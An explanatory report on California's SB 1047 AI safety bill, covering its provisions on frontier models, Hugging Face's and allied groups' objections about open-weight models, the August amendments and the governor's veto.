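# Hugging Face and Clément Delangue's opposition to California's SB 1047

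## What SB 1047 would have required and why it mattered to Hugging Face

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models responsible for guarding against catastrophic misuse. Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing open AI models, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the bill as harmful to open-source AI. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

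### Open-weight models

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call these models "open source", though many of their developers keep the training data private and attach conditions to the licence.

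Much of the appeal of open weights is that people can fine-tune them, which means training an existing model further to change its behaviour or fit it to a task. Fine-tuning usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training. A hospital can fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, but someone else can use the same technique to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Much of the argument over SB 1047 and open models stems from that possibility.

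A developer that serves a model from its own machines can log what people ask, close an abuser's account, patch a weakness or shut the model down. It can't do any of this to a copy once someone has downloaded the weights. The copy runs on other people's hardware, with no connection to the developer, and keeps running even if the developer deletes the original. A licence may forbid some uses, but enforcing it means finding the user and going to court.

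### Which models the bill covered

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill and amended it several times. This section describes the provisions of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

SB 1047's duties would have applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model would have qualified if training it took more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A model would also have qualified if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, and whoever did the fine-tuning would have counted as the new model's developer. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two operation thresholds every year, and the dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation.

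The open-weight models of the day fell below the bill's compute threshold. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold, to train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it had published by summer 2024. In practice, the bill concerned the next generation of open-weight models.

The bill also regulated "covered model derivatives," which could be exact copies of a covered model, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, or copies fine-tuned too lightly to count as new covered models. The wording for fine-tuned copies seems to contain a drafting error. It covers only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, so the cheaper ones, which are nearly all of them, count as neither covered models nor derivatives. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, the clause covers only fine-tunes costing between roughly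 $10 million and $30 million. A court might have read it more broadly, since the bill included an instruction to construe it liberally. Developers would also have had to test for the effects of fine-tuning, whatever the fine-tuning cost.

What they had to guard against was "critical harm". The term covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
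- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

For a harm to count under SB 1047, the model had to cause or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so repeating a public textbook created no liability. It also excluded harm done by a larger piece of software if the model had contributed nothing material to that harm.

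### What developers had to do

Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its safeguards, its tests for critical harm and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it, and senior staff would have been responsible for compliance. The developer would have had to review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

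A company can write such a protocol whether or not it plans to publish the weights, but writing one for an open release is harder because the protocol would have had to explain how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the Legislature defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The developer of a closed model can largely prevent these modifications, while the developer of an open model has to assume that somebody will make them.

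Before training a model, the developer would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as shutting down the model's training and any models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. Copies that other people had downloaded fall outside that definition on any ordinary meaning of control, though the bill did not define the word. A quick reader could miss this limit, and without it the requirement sounds like a ban on open weights, since nobody can shut down a file on a stranger's computer.

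The next set of duties applied before a developer released a model for commercial or public use, which would have included publishing its weights. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care, the standard in ordinary negligence law, to put in safeguards against critical harm from the model and its derivatives, and to ensure that people could trace each model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

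These clauses were the least suited to downloadable weights. The Legislature limited the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control, but it did not limit these clauses that way. A developer of open weights would have owed care over copies it could not reach. It could have exercised that care only before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by building in safeguards that survive fine-tuning, though nobody knew how to build such safeguards reliably. Tracing would have been difficult for the same reason. A company that hosts a model can keep logs and mark the output, but a user who holds the weights can turn the marking off. The tracing duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", and a developer could have argued that a duty of reasonable care does not require the impossible. A court would still have had to decide whether publishing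 the weights was itself reasonable.

The developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release and every year after, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to cover the critical harms the model might enable, the risk that the protocol would not prevent them, and how the signatory had verified compliance. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents, including theft of the weights, within 72 hours of learning of them. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined compliance each year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the findings.

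The duration of these requirements posed a smaller problem. The annual statement would have been due for as long as the model remained in public use or available for it, and the developer would have had to keep its records for five years after that. A company that retired a closed model would know when those five years began, but a developer that had published weights might never know, because strangers could keep reposting them.

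The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sought damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, that would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability under it to users in exchange for access to a developer's products. Licences for open weights routinely disclaim the developer's liability, but those disclaimers would have offered little protection under the bill.

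The bill's remaining parts have little to do with how a developer distributes its models. The bill would have barred retaliation against employees who reported violations or unreasonable risks to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and it applied to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. CalCompute, a proposed public cloud ideally housed within the University of California, was meant to widen access to computing power. The bill provided only for a consortium to design it, and only once the state had budgeted the money.

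### Hugging Face's business and its stake

Delangue founded Hugging Face with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf in 2016. The company first made a chatbot app and later turned to tools for AI developers. Its website, the Hub, is roughly a GitHub for models. Developers upload weights, and other people download them, discuss them and post modified versions. The Hub passed a million models in September 2024, nearly all of them made outside the company. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a free software library that many developers use to run and fine-tune models.

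Sharing public models on the Hub is free. Hugging Face earns money from subscriptions, especially from businesses that want private storage and access controls, and from renting customers computing power to run models. In August 2023, investors including Google, Amazon and Nvidia valued the company at $4.5 billion. Its business depends on a steady supply of good open models. Other companies pay to train the most expensive ones and can stop publishing them at any time.

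Hosting a model for others to download would not by itself have brought duties under the bill. The California Legislature defined a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model or fine-tunes one above the threshold. Apart from developers, the bill bound their contractors (on whistleblowing), their auditors and the operators of large computing clusters. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyses the March version, similarly summarises the safeguard duties as falling on developers of powerful models and on those who supply the computing power to train them.

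Hugging Face rented out computing power, but it relied heavily on the big cloud companies for that capacity and did not operate on the scale covered by the bill's rules for computing clusters. Those rules would have required operators to identify customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model, ask what they meant to do with it, and be able to shut their work down. They applied only to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard training processor of the time, depending on the numerical precision.

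Hugging Face was also far from being a covered developer. BLOOM, the largest language model it had helped to train, took about 4 × 10^23 operations in 2022, less than half a percent of the bill's threshold.

One clause might have affected hosts indirectly. It would have required a developer's protocol to make compliance a condition for anyone to "train, operate, possess, and provide external access to" the model. Hugging Face possesses copies of the models on the Hub and gives the public access to them. The drafters may have had only the developer's staff and business partners in mind, but a cautious developer could have read the clause as a reason to impose terms on the Hub or stay off it. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a developer to withdraw a model, which would presumably have ended its listing on the Hub.

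So the bill would have affected Hugging Face mostly through the developers whose models it hosts. If Meta or another large developer had decided that publishing weights was too legally risky, Hugging Face would have lost some of the models that draw people to the Hub, along with the fine-tuned versions that users build from them.

### The bill's passage, February to September 2024

- **7 February:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
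- **2 April:** The Senate Judiciary Committee hears the bill.
- **21 May:** The Senate passes it, 32–1.
- **5 June to 22 August:** Legislators amend it repeatedly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five new versions in these weeks, the last two dated 19 and 22 August.
- **28 August:** The Assembly passes the amended bill, 48–16.
- **29 August:** The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
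- **9 September:** The bill goes to the governor.
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoes it.

The 48–16 Assembly vote comes from the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists every member's vote by name. LAist reported 41–9 in *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*, and Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Wiener's office also gave the final Senate tally as 29–9, which was one vote short.

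The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener's office featured Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, most prominently among its supporters. OpenAI, the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Hugging Face stated its own objections in a letter that August.

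## What Hugging Face objected to, and how far the objections hold

Before the veto, Hugging Face criticised SB 1047 in a July 2024 interview with one of its researchers and in an August letter it signed with two other organisations. Both times it accepted the bill's purpose but objected to the drafting.

### The company's statements

The researcher, Yacine Jernite, told Fortune magazine that the bill's aim of making AI developers more accountable was "definitely in line with" positions Hugging Face had taken on earlier proposals, but he thought the drafting misunderstood who trains AI models (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, 15 July). He said that public and philanthropic organisations and coalitions of researchers train them too, alongside large companies building products. He added that the public hears less about these groups' models, but scientists and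 regulators depend on these models to understand the technology.

On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains open models. They also sent the letter to members of the Assembly and to Governor Newsom's office, according to Mozilla (2024). The three organisations praised the plan for CalCompute, the public cloud, and thanked Wiener's staff for working with outsiders. They then raised four objections and asked Wiener to:

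- define "reasonable assurance", the standard developers had to meet, in consultation with open-source developers, academics and businesses;
- reconsider duties that a developer acting in good faith might be unable to fulfil, especially the testing of modified copies;
- set clear rules in the statute for how the new Frontier Model Division would update the compute threshold;
- broaden the definition of an open-source model.

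In closing, they went further than this list and asked for "significant changes related to the legislation's fundamental structure", but the only principle they offered for a new structure was that responsibility should depend on technical feasibility and the effect on end users.

They did not ask for a veto, though a separate *Open Letter* with 228 signatories did. Mozilla moved closer to that position at the end of August, when its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives".

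Hugging Face was not among the roughly 60 organisations whose positions the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed in its analysis for the 18 June hearing. It was represented indirectly by the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that names Hugging Face among its founding members and collaborators. The alliance publicly raised concerns about the bill in May. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress listed the alliance as an opponent of the bill but did not list Hugging Face.

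Delangue's own role before the veto is harder to document. After the veto, Andrew Ng thanked him in *A victory for innovation and open source* as one of the people who had helped defeat the bill and who "championed openness", but Ng did not cite a particular statement. The interview and the letter are evidence of the company's position but don't establish what Delangue himself argued that summer.

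### Research coalitions

Hugging Face had led a coalition of the kind Jernite described. In 2021 and 2022 it coordinated BigScience, in which more than a thousand researchers built BLOOM, an open multilingual language model, on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and was trained on 366 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so BLOOM required about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, 1/260 of the bill's computing threshold. The French research agencies' grant of computing time was worth an estimated €3 million, far below the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

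A coalition would therefore have had to work on a far larger scale before the bill applied to it. If one had, Jernite's criticism would have had some merit. The June text, printed with the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, counted any "group of persons acting in concert" as a possible developer, which describes a research coalition well. But it also required a chief technology officer or "a more senior corporate officer" to certify compliance every year, and a coalition may have nobody in such a post. Donated computing time would not have kept a project below the dollar threshold, because developers had to value their computing at cloud market prices whatever they had paid.

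Public organisations, which Jernite also mentioned, may not have been covered by the bill at all. The same definition covered companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization", so a government laboratory apparently would not have counted as a developer. A court might have had to decide whether a state university did.

### The meaning of "reasonable assurance"

According to the chronology in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the 3 July version of the bill was current when the three organisations wrote. The definition they quoted from it also appears in the June text. A developer's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative of one, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The drafters defined the phrase only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty".

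The signatories were right to call this open-ended. The definition rules out the highest possible standard but doesn't specify which lower one applies. A developer also had to judge both how much certainty was reasonable and how much risk was reasonable.

Wiener (2024) had already answered a broader version of this complaint in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on 20 May. He argued that California law already required everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage. Anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer, and nobody could confidently predict how a court would rule. In his view, the bill made the law clearer by specifying what reasonable care meant for developers of the largest models. It left the technical detail to industry practice and standards from the National Institute of Standards and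 Technology (NIST) so that the statute would not quickly become outdated.

The June text gave developers some of this help. It required them to consider guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division. The Division would also have drafted model jury instructions, which had to take into account how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar developers, whether the developer had followed its own protocol, and how carefully it had investigated the risks. Once the guidance existed, a company could have used these factors to judge roughly where it stood.

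Wiener's comparison with existing law had a weakness, however, because a judge could have read "reasonable assurance" as stricter than the ordinary duty he had in mind. Negligence depends on whether someone acted carefully, while "assurance" suggests a promise about the result. Accountants use "reasonable assurance" for a high, though not absolute, level of confidence. If Wiener meant reasonable care, the bill could have used those words, as it did after the August amendments.

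The vagueness was more worrying because, under the June text, an officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener pointed out that perjury means deliberately lying, not making an honest mistake. This addresses the fear of prison, but an honest officer still wouldn't know how much testing was enough.

### Responsibility for modified copies

The signatories' second objection was that developers would have to certify things they could not know. They compared an AI model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that no criminal will use it to write a ransom note. They added that developers of general-purpose tools could control users only by invading their privacy.

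The comparison to a word processor used for a ransom note is a poor one, because a ransom note is nowhere near a critical harm as the bill defined it, and a word processor gives a kidnapper almost nothing that a pen would not. SB 1047 was aimed at models that might give someone a dangerous ability. The June text excluded harm from information that was already public, and it did not require developers to monitor what people did with downloaded copies.

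The journalist Timothy B. Lee offered a better comparison, to trucks, in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Unlike a word processor, a truck can contribute a great deal to a disaster, since one filled with fertiliser and diesel fuel makes a powerful bomb. If manufacturers had to certify that nobody would use their trucks for a critical harm, they might be unable to comply, yet few people would want to ban trucks.

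The objection had a firmer basis in the bill's treatment of derivatives. The June text required a developer to identify tests that would provide reasonable assurance about "covered model derivatives" as well as the original model. It also required safeguards to prevent those derivatives from causing critical harm. A copy counted as a derivative even if it was fine-tuned with very little computing, as long as the fine-tuning used fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations.

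The Assembly privacy committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of all copies fine-tuned with less computing than the bill's threshold. "It is not clear that this is possible," it wrote. The committee noted that the threshold was nearly a third of the computing needed to train a covered model. OpenAI's guidance was that 50 to 100 examples, or up to about 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour through fine-tuning. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which is 65 million times as many. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027, so the problem would have remained at least until then.

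Wiener's replies dealt with only part of this. In May he stressed that developers no longer had to be able to shut a model down once they had released its weights. Many open-source developers had worried about this, but the August letter did not raise it. He also wrote that developers whose tests found no extremely hazardous capabilities would be "in the clear", but tests of an open model had to allow for what other people might do to it. In September he told the news service MLex, for *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), that developers were not responsible once someone had turned an open model into what was effectively a different one. But fine-tuning a model past the threshold set in June would have cost about $30 million. Removing only a model's safeguards would have cost a tiny fraction of that, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result.

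His argument about timing was better. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he held that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open models. Fines are unlikely to deter terrorists, and a law that held only users responsible would give developers no reason to take precautions before release.

Wiener also argued, as Goldman reported, that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the developer had failed to test its model or reduce the risk. This understated the state's powers, because the June text also let the attorney general act on an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener acknowledged in his May letter that the state could block a release on that ground. Even so, a developer that had tested seriously and taken precautions would have had a reasonable defence.

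Lee doubted that being able to argue that a risk was reasonable would be enough for Meta, the most important publisher of large open models at the time. If someone fine-tuned away the refusals in one of its Llama models and used the model in a cyberattack costing more than $500 million, Meta could argue that the risk had been reasonable because many more people had used the same model to find and repair security flaws. Courts often weigh an activity's usefulness against its dangers in negligence cases. Lee found it hard to predict whether the argument would succeed, and he expected cautious lawyers to advise Meta against publishing any model above the threshold.

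Some of the bill's supporters accepted that outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Lee that if SB 1047 stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Whether he was right depends on how dangerous the models are. If a model could help a small group kill thousands of people, and fine-tuning could easily unlock that ability, a safety law should keep its weights from being released. If the danger is closer to that of a truck, the public loses a useful tool for little gain in safety. The signatories did not discuss the first possibility, but they did show that the June text required an assurance about modified copies that nobody knew how to give. This was the strongest of their four objections.

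### The compute threshold

The signatories also predicted that startups, researchers and universities would soon train models above the threshold. They complained that the Frontier Model Division would have "broad latitude" to decide which models the bill covered from 2027.

They did not mention the $100 million condition, which the Division had no power to change. As computing gets cheaper, the condition exempts larger and larger models. If the price of computing halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill. The condition also limited what an overzealous regulator could do. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, would have brought almost no additional developers under the bill, since a run of that size cost only about $10 million.

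The prediction fits the bill's earlier versions better. In the spring, SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Better training methods would have brought ever cheaper models within that definition. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned at the time that the thresholds would be obsolete "within a year", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In June, Wiener dropped the performance test and added the dollar condition. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that this might make the law "toothless", because companies were learning to build better models for less money and might never need to spend $100 million on one.

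Later models partly confirm each forecast. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. The model is efficient, using only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, and DeepSeek put the cost of the computing at under $6 million. One of the best open models of its day would therefore have been exempt on both computing and cost. By outside estimates, xAI, a startup less than two years old, passed the threshold of 10^26 operations with Grok 3 in February 2025, but it had raised more than $10 billion. Neither company resembles the small companies and universities the signatories wanted to protect.

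They had better grounds for concern about fine-tuning, though they did not make this argument. The June text set no minimum cost for a fine-tuned model to count as a new covered model. From 2027 the Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold so far that a small company adapting someone else's covered model became a developer itself, with all the duties of one. A lower threshold would have relieved the original developer of responsibility for more of the modified copies, but moved that burden onto smaller firms. The final bill addressed this with a $10 million minimum.

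The bill already included most of what the signatories wanted on thresholds. They asked for regular updates in consultation with academia, civil society, open-source developers and businesses. The June text required new regulations every year from 2027 and required the Division to consider input from academics, industry, government and "the open-source community". Of the groups the signatories named, only civil society was missing. The Division also had to consider how much computing had gone into models likely to cause critical harm, which would have given it grounds to raise the threshold if models trained with 10^26 operations proved harmless.

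### The definition of open source

The June text defined an open-source AI model as one that is "made freely available and that may be freely modified and redistributed". The signatories replied that developers often attach legal or technical limits to open models to discourage misuse. That was true of the best-known ones. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 prohibits a list of uses and requires the largest technology companies to ask permission. BLOOM, which Hugging Face helped build, also has a licence that forbids harmful uses, so it might not have qualified as open source under the bill.

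The narrow wording would have done these developers little harm. In the provisions that the Assembly privacy committee printed, the defined term appears only in the tasks of an advisory committee. This body would have written guidelines for testing open-source models that could not cause critical harm, advised on incentives such as tax credits for models too small for the bill to cover, and commented on future legislation. A developer with a restrictive licence might have missed a tax credit if the state ever created one. Its safety duties depended on the size and cost of the model, so they would have been the same under any definition.

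The signatories suggested drawing up a broader definition with a body such as the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. That October, the initiative published a definition of open-source AI that was stricter than the bill's. It requires developers to let people use a system for any purpose, which rules out licences like those of Llama and BLOOM, and to disclose detailed information about their training data.

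## How the amendments changed the bill and how open-model advocates responded

Wiener had changed SB 1047 to address some of open-source developers' concerns before Hugging Face signed the joint letter of 8 August. A week later, he announced a larger set of amendments, which replaced several clauses the letter criticised but left developers with most of their responsibility for modified copies of their models.

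### Changes before August

The shutdown requirement was the first major concern to ease. By May, Wiener was telling developers that the requirement ended when they released a model. The June text required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, including exact copies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection promised that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

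The June definition also listed "a covered model" without specifying that the developer had to control it. By 22 August, the Legislature had added "controlled by a developer" to that item too. Wiener told MLex that developers would have to shut down only models in their possession.

Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the $100 million condition, which Wiener added in June, "severely weakens" the bill. The privacy committee's June amendments, by contrast, made the bill stricter for developers. They removed the "limited duty exemption", which had let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that its model had no hazardous capabilities. After that, the full set of duties would have applied even to a harmless model if it was large and expensive enough.

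Opponents thought the summer changes did little for open models. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that large open models would remain hard to develop or use in California because the bill required developers to prevent downstream modifications. That was an overstatement, since under the June text developers had to protect only the model and the derivatives they controlled against unsafe modification. But the worry had some basis, because the separate duty to stop derivatives from causing critical harm was not limited to derivatives the developer controlled.

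### The August amendments

Wiener announced the main amendments on 15 August, and the Legislature printed the revised text on 19 and 22 August. Nathan Calvin listed the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the June text with the final wording in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

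| Subject | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board approving its rules |
| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Fine-tuned model counts as a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million |
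| Outside audits | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 |
| Basis for civil penalties | Cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Cost of the computing used to train it |

The July version had the same fine-tuning rule as the June text, judging by two law firms' summaries. Orrick (2024) and Foley & Lardner (2024) both gave the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations with no minimum cost, so the $10 million minimum appears to date from August.

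Calvin noted that even with the perjury clause removed, existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would apply. The change mattered more to an honest officer than to a dishonest one, because officers would no longer have had to swear to a judgement about how a new technology might behave.

The June text had left the factors for judging a developer's conduct to the Frontier Model Division's model jury instructions. The final bill itself listed factors for judging "reasonable care", including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers, though it called them "relevant but not conclusive".

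Some critics still found this too vague. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued in a comment on the veto letter that developers would copy one another because that would be their safest defence in court. New approaches to safety would then look legally risky. The comparison with other developers does create some pressure to conform. But the bill also let a developer argue that its protocol was superior, and negligence law already treats common practice as evidence of what is reasonable.

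The amendments narrowed enforcement in some ways and widened it in others. The June text limited court orders and damages to cases of harm or imminent danger, but put no such limit on civil penalties. The final text applied that limit to most penalties against developers and dropped it from court orders. Calvin argued that California law already set a high bar for injunctions, which are available only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. The final bill no longer named deletion of a model's weights as a possible remedy, though a court could still have granted any other relief it thought appropriate.

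A few amendments tightened the bill. Audits would have started two years earlier, and developers would have had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports. Foley & Lardner had pointed out in July that the ban on using a dangerous model did not clearly cover a company's private use. In the final text, the ban covered any use other than training, evaluation and legal compliance.

### How far the amendments met the joint letter's requests

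Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked Wiener to define "reasonable assurance" more clearly. He instead replaced the phrase with a standard that courts had applied for generations, which met the request in substance. Some uncertainty was bound to remain, because courts had never applied that standard to the release of a very large AI model.

The amendments partly met their request about duties that a good-faith developer might be unable to fulfil. Under the final text, a developer had to take reasonable care in evaluating the risks of its model and derivatives, but no longer had to promise a result. It could also record the specific tests before release instead of choosing them before training. But it still had to test for the effects of modifications and take reasonable care to stop derivatives, including copies it could not reach, from causing critical harm.

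Wiener gave the signatories little on the compute threshold. He abolished the Frontier Model Division, but the Government Operations Agency inherited its power to reset the number of operations. The agency had to consult much the same groups as before, which still didn't include civil society. One change in wording may have given the regulator more freedom. The June text required the definition to target models posing "the greatest risk" of enabling critical harms, and the final text changed this to "significant risk".

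The signatories also wanted a broader definition of an open-source model. The Legislature instead removed the definition and the advisory committee whose work depended on it. Open-source developers kept a seat on the board.

Wiener did not make the changes to the bill's "fundamental structure" that the letter requested. SB 1047 still placed duties on developers before anyone had misused their models.

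The letter may not have caused the changes that matched its requests. Calvin credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, but didn't name any of them. The AI company Anthropic had asked Wiener in July to abolish the Division and to make the quality of a developer's safety protocol a factor in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. The August amendments made both changes.

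The letter's publication date also caused some confusion. Mozilla posted it on 19 August, four days after Wiener announced the amendments, with an introduction that did not mention them. Anyone who first read it there would have seen attacks on a standard and a state office that Wiener had already agreed to remove.

### Who would have answered for a fine-tuned copy

Suppose a company releases the weights of a covered model and two outsiders fine-tune it, one spending $2 million on computing and the other $12 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the first uses about 2 × 10^24 operations and the second about 1.2 × 10^25.

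Under the June text, both fine-tuned models were derivatives because each used fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original company had to provide reasonable assurance about them as well as about its own model. Neither outsider had any duties as a developer.

The final text would not have made the outsider responsible for the $12 million version, even though it cost more than the new $10 million threshold. A fine-tuned model had to meet both the cost and computing thresholds to become a new covered model, and this one used less than half the computing required. It remained a derivative, so the original company still had to take reasonable care over it. The outsider would have become the developer only if computing had been about 60 percent cheaper, so that $12 million bought 3 × 10^25 operations. In that case, the outsider would have been responsible under the June text as well.

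The $2 million version is harder to classify because, read literally, the final text's flawed definition of a derivative left it out. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) reproduced the odd wording in a summary of the bill. The original company still could not have ignored such copies. Its protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with fine-tuning, and it could not release the original model if that model posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm. If the outsider had only removed the model's refusals, and the dangerous ability came from the original training, the state could have argued that the original model had enabled the harm.

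Calvin said this responsibility was limited, because the original developer would not have "materially enabled" the harm if a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. The final text accordingly excluded harms that the developer's creation or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. But few criminals could have built a substitute for a model that cost more than $100 million to train, so the exclusion would seldom have helped developers.

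The $10 million cost threshold would have mattered more from 2027, when regulators could change the computing threshold. If they had lowered it to 10^24 operations for fine-tuning, both outsiders would have counted as developers with the full set of duties under the June text, but only the one who spent $12 million would have under the final text. The amendment therefore protected small companies that adapted other people's models. It did much less for Meta or any other company deciding whether to publish a large model.

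### Mozilla and the AI Alliance

Mozilla remained opposed after the Legislature passed the bill. It acknowledged "many of the positive changes" in a statement but argued that SB 1047 would concentrate AI in the hands of a few large companies. It singled out the Board of Frontier Models' oversight of the computing thresholds, and complained that the bill did not require regulators to update them as AI proved safe. The bill did require yearly updates, but Mozilla was right that developers had no guarantee of relief, because regulators did not have to raise a threshold when models above it proved harmless.

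Mozilla issued the statement alone, without Hugging Face or EleutherAI. The statement did not use the word "veto", but Newsom could hardly have both signed the bill and pursued the alternatives Mozilla asked for.

The AI Alliance openly favoured a veto, arguing that it "would allow for a more balanced approach". In a members' statement, it predicted that the bill would burden open-source development, limit startups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary systems. Hugging Face had been a partner since IBM and Meta launched the alliance in December 2023, but the statement carries only the alliance's name and does not show whether Hugging Face helped write it or approved it.

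### Individual critics and investors

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, commented on an earlier version of the bill in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He compared a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, and wanted lawmakers to regulate the use of AI in areas such as health care and critical infrastructure instead of its development. He also objected to the fees that the Frontier Model Division could charge. The amendments later removed both the Division and its fees.

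Howard made a more precise argument in his June 2024 essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI*, criticising the bill for using "release" and "deploy" without defining them. Releasing a model means making its weights available, while deploying one means using it in a product or service. He thought the bill as written would cover almost no large models, but that if lawmakers or courts extended it to them, it would block large open-source releases altogether. Lawmakers resolved the point against him in the final text, which applied its duties before a developer made a model "available for commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", including by publishing the weights. The bill did not ban such releases, but it treated them no more leniently than hosted services.

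Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, also wanted to regulate applications. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The comparison works well for everyday harms, where the person building the product knows most about the danger, but less well if the model supplies the expertise for a weapon, because a terrorist will not comply with rules on applications. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on social media that holding developers liable for other people's misuse would stop them from distributing open models.

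The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August in reply to his July letter about the firm's public comments. It called his intention to protect Californians laudable but argued that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the United States' lead in AI. The firm wrote this before the bill was amended but remained opposed afterwards, and three people from Andreessen Horowitz and its crypto arm signed the September letter asking for a veto.

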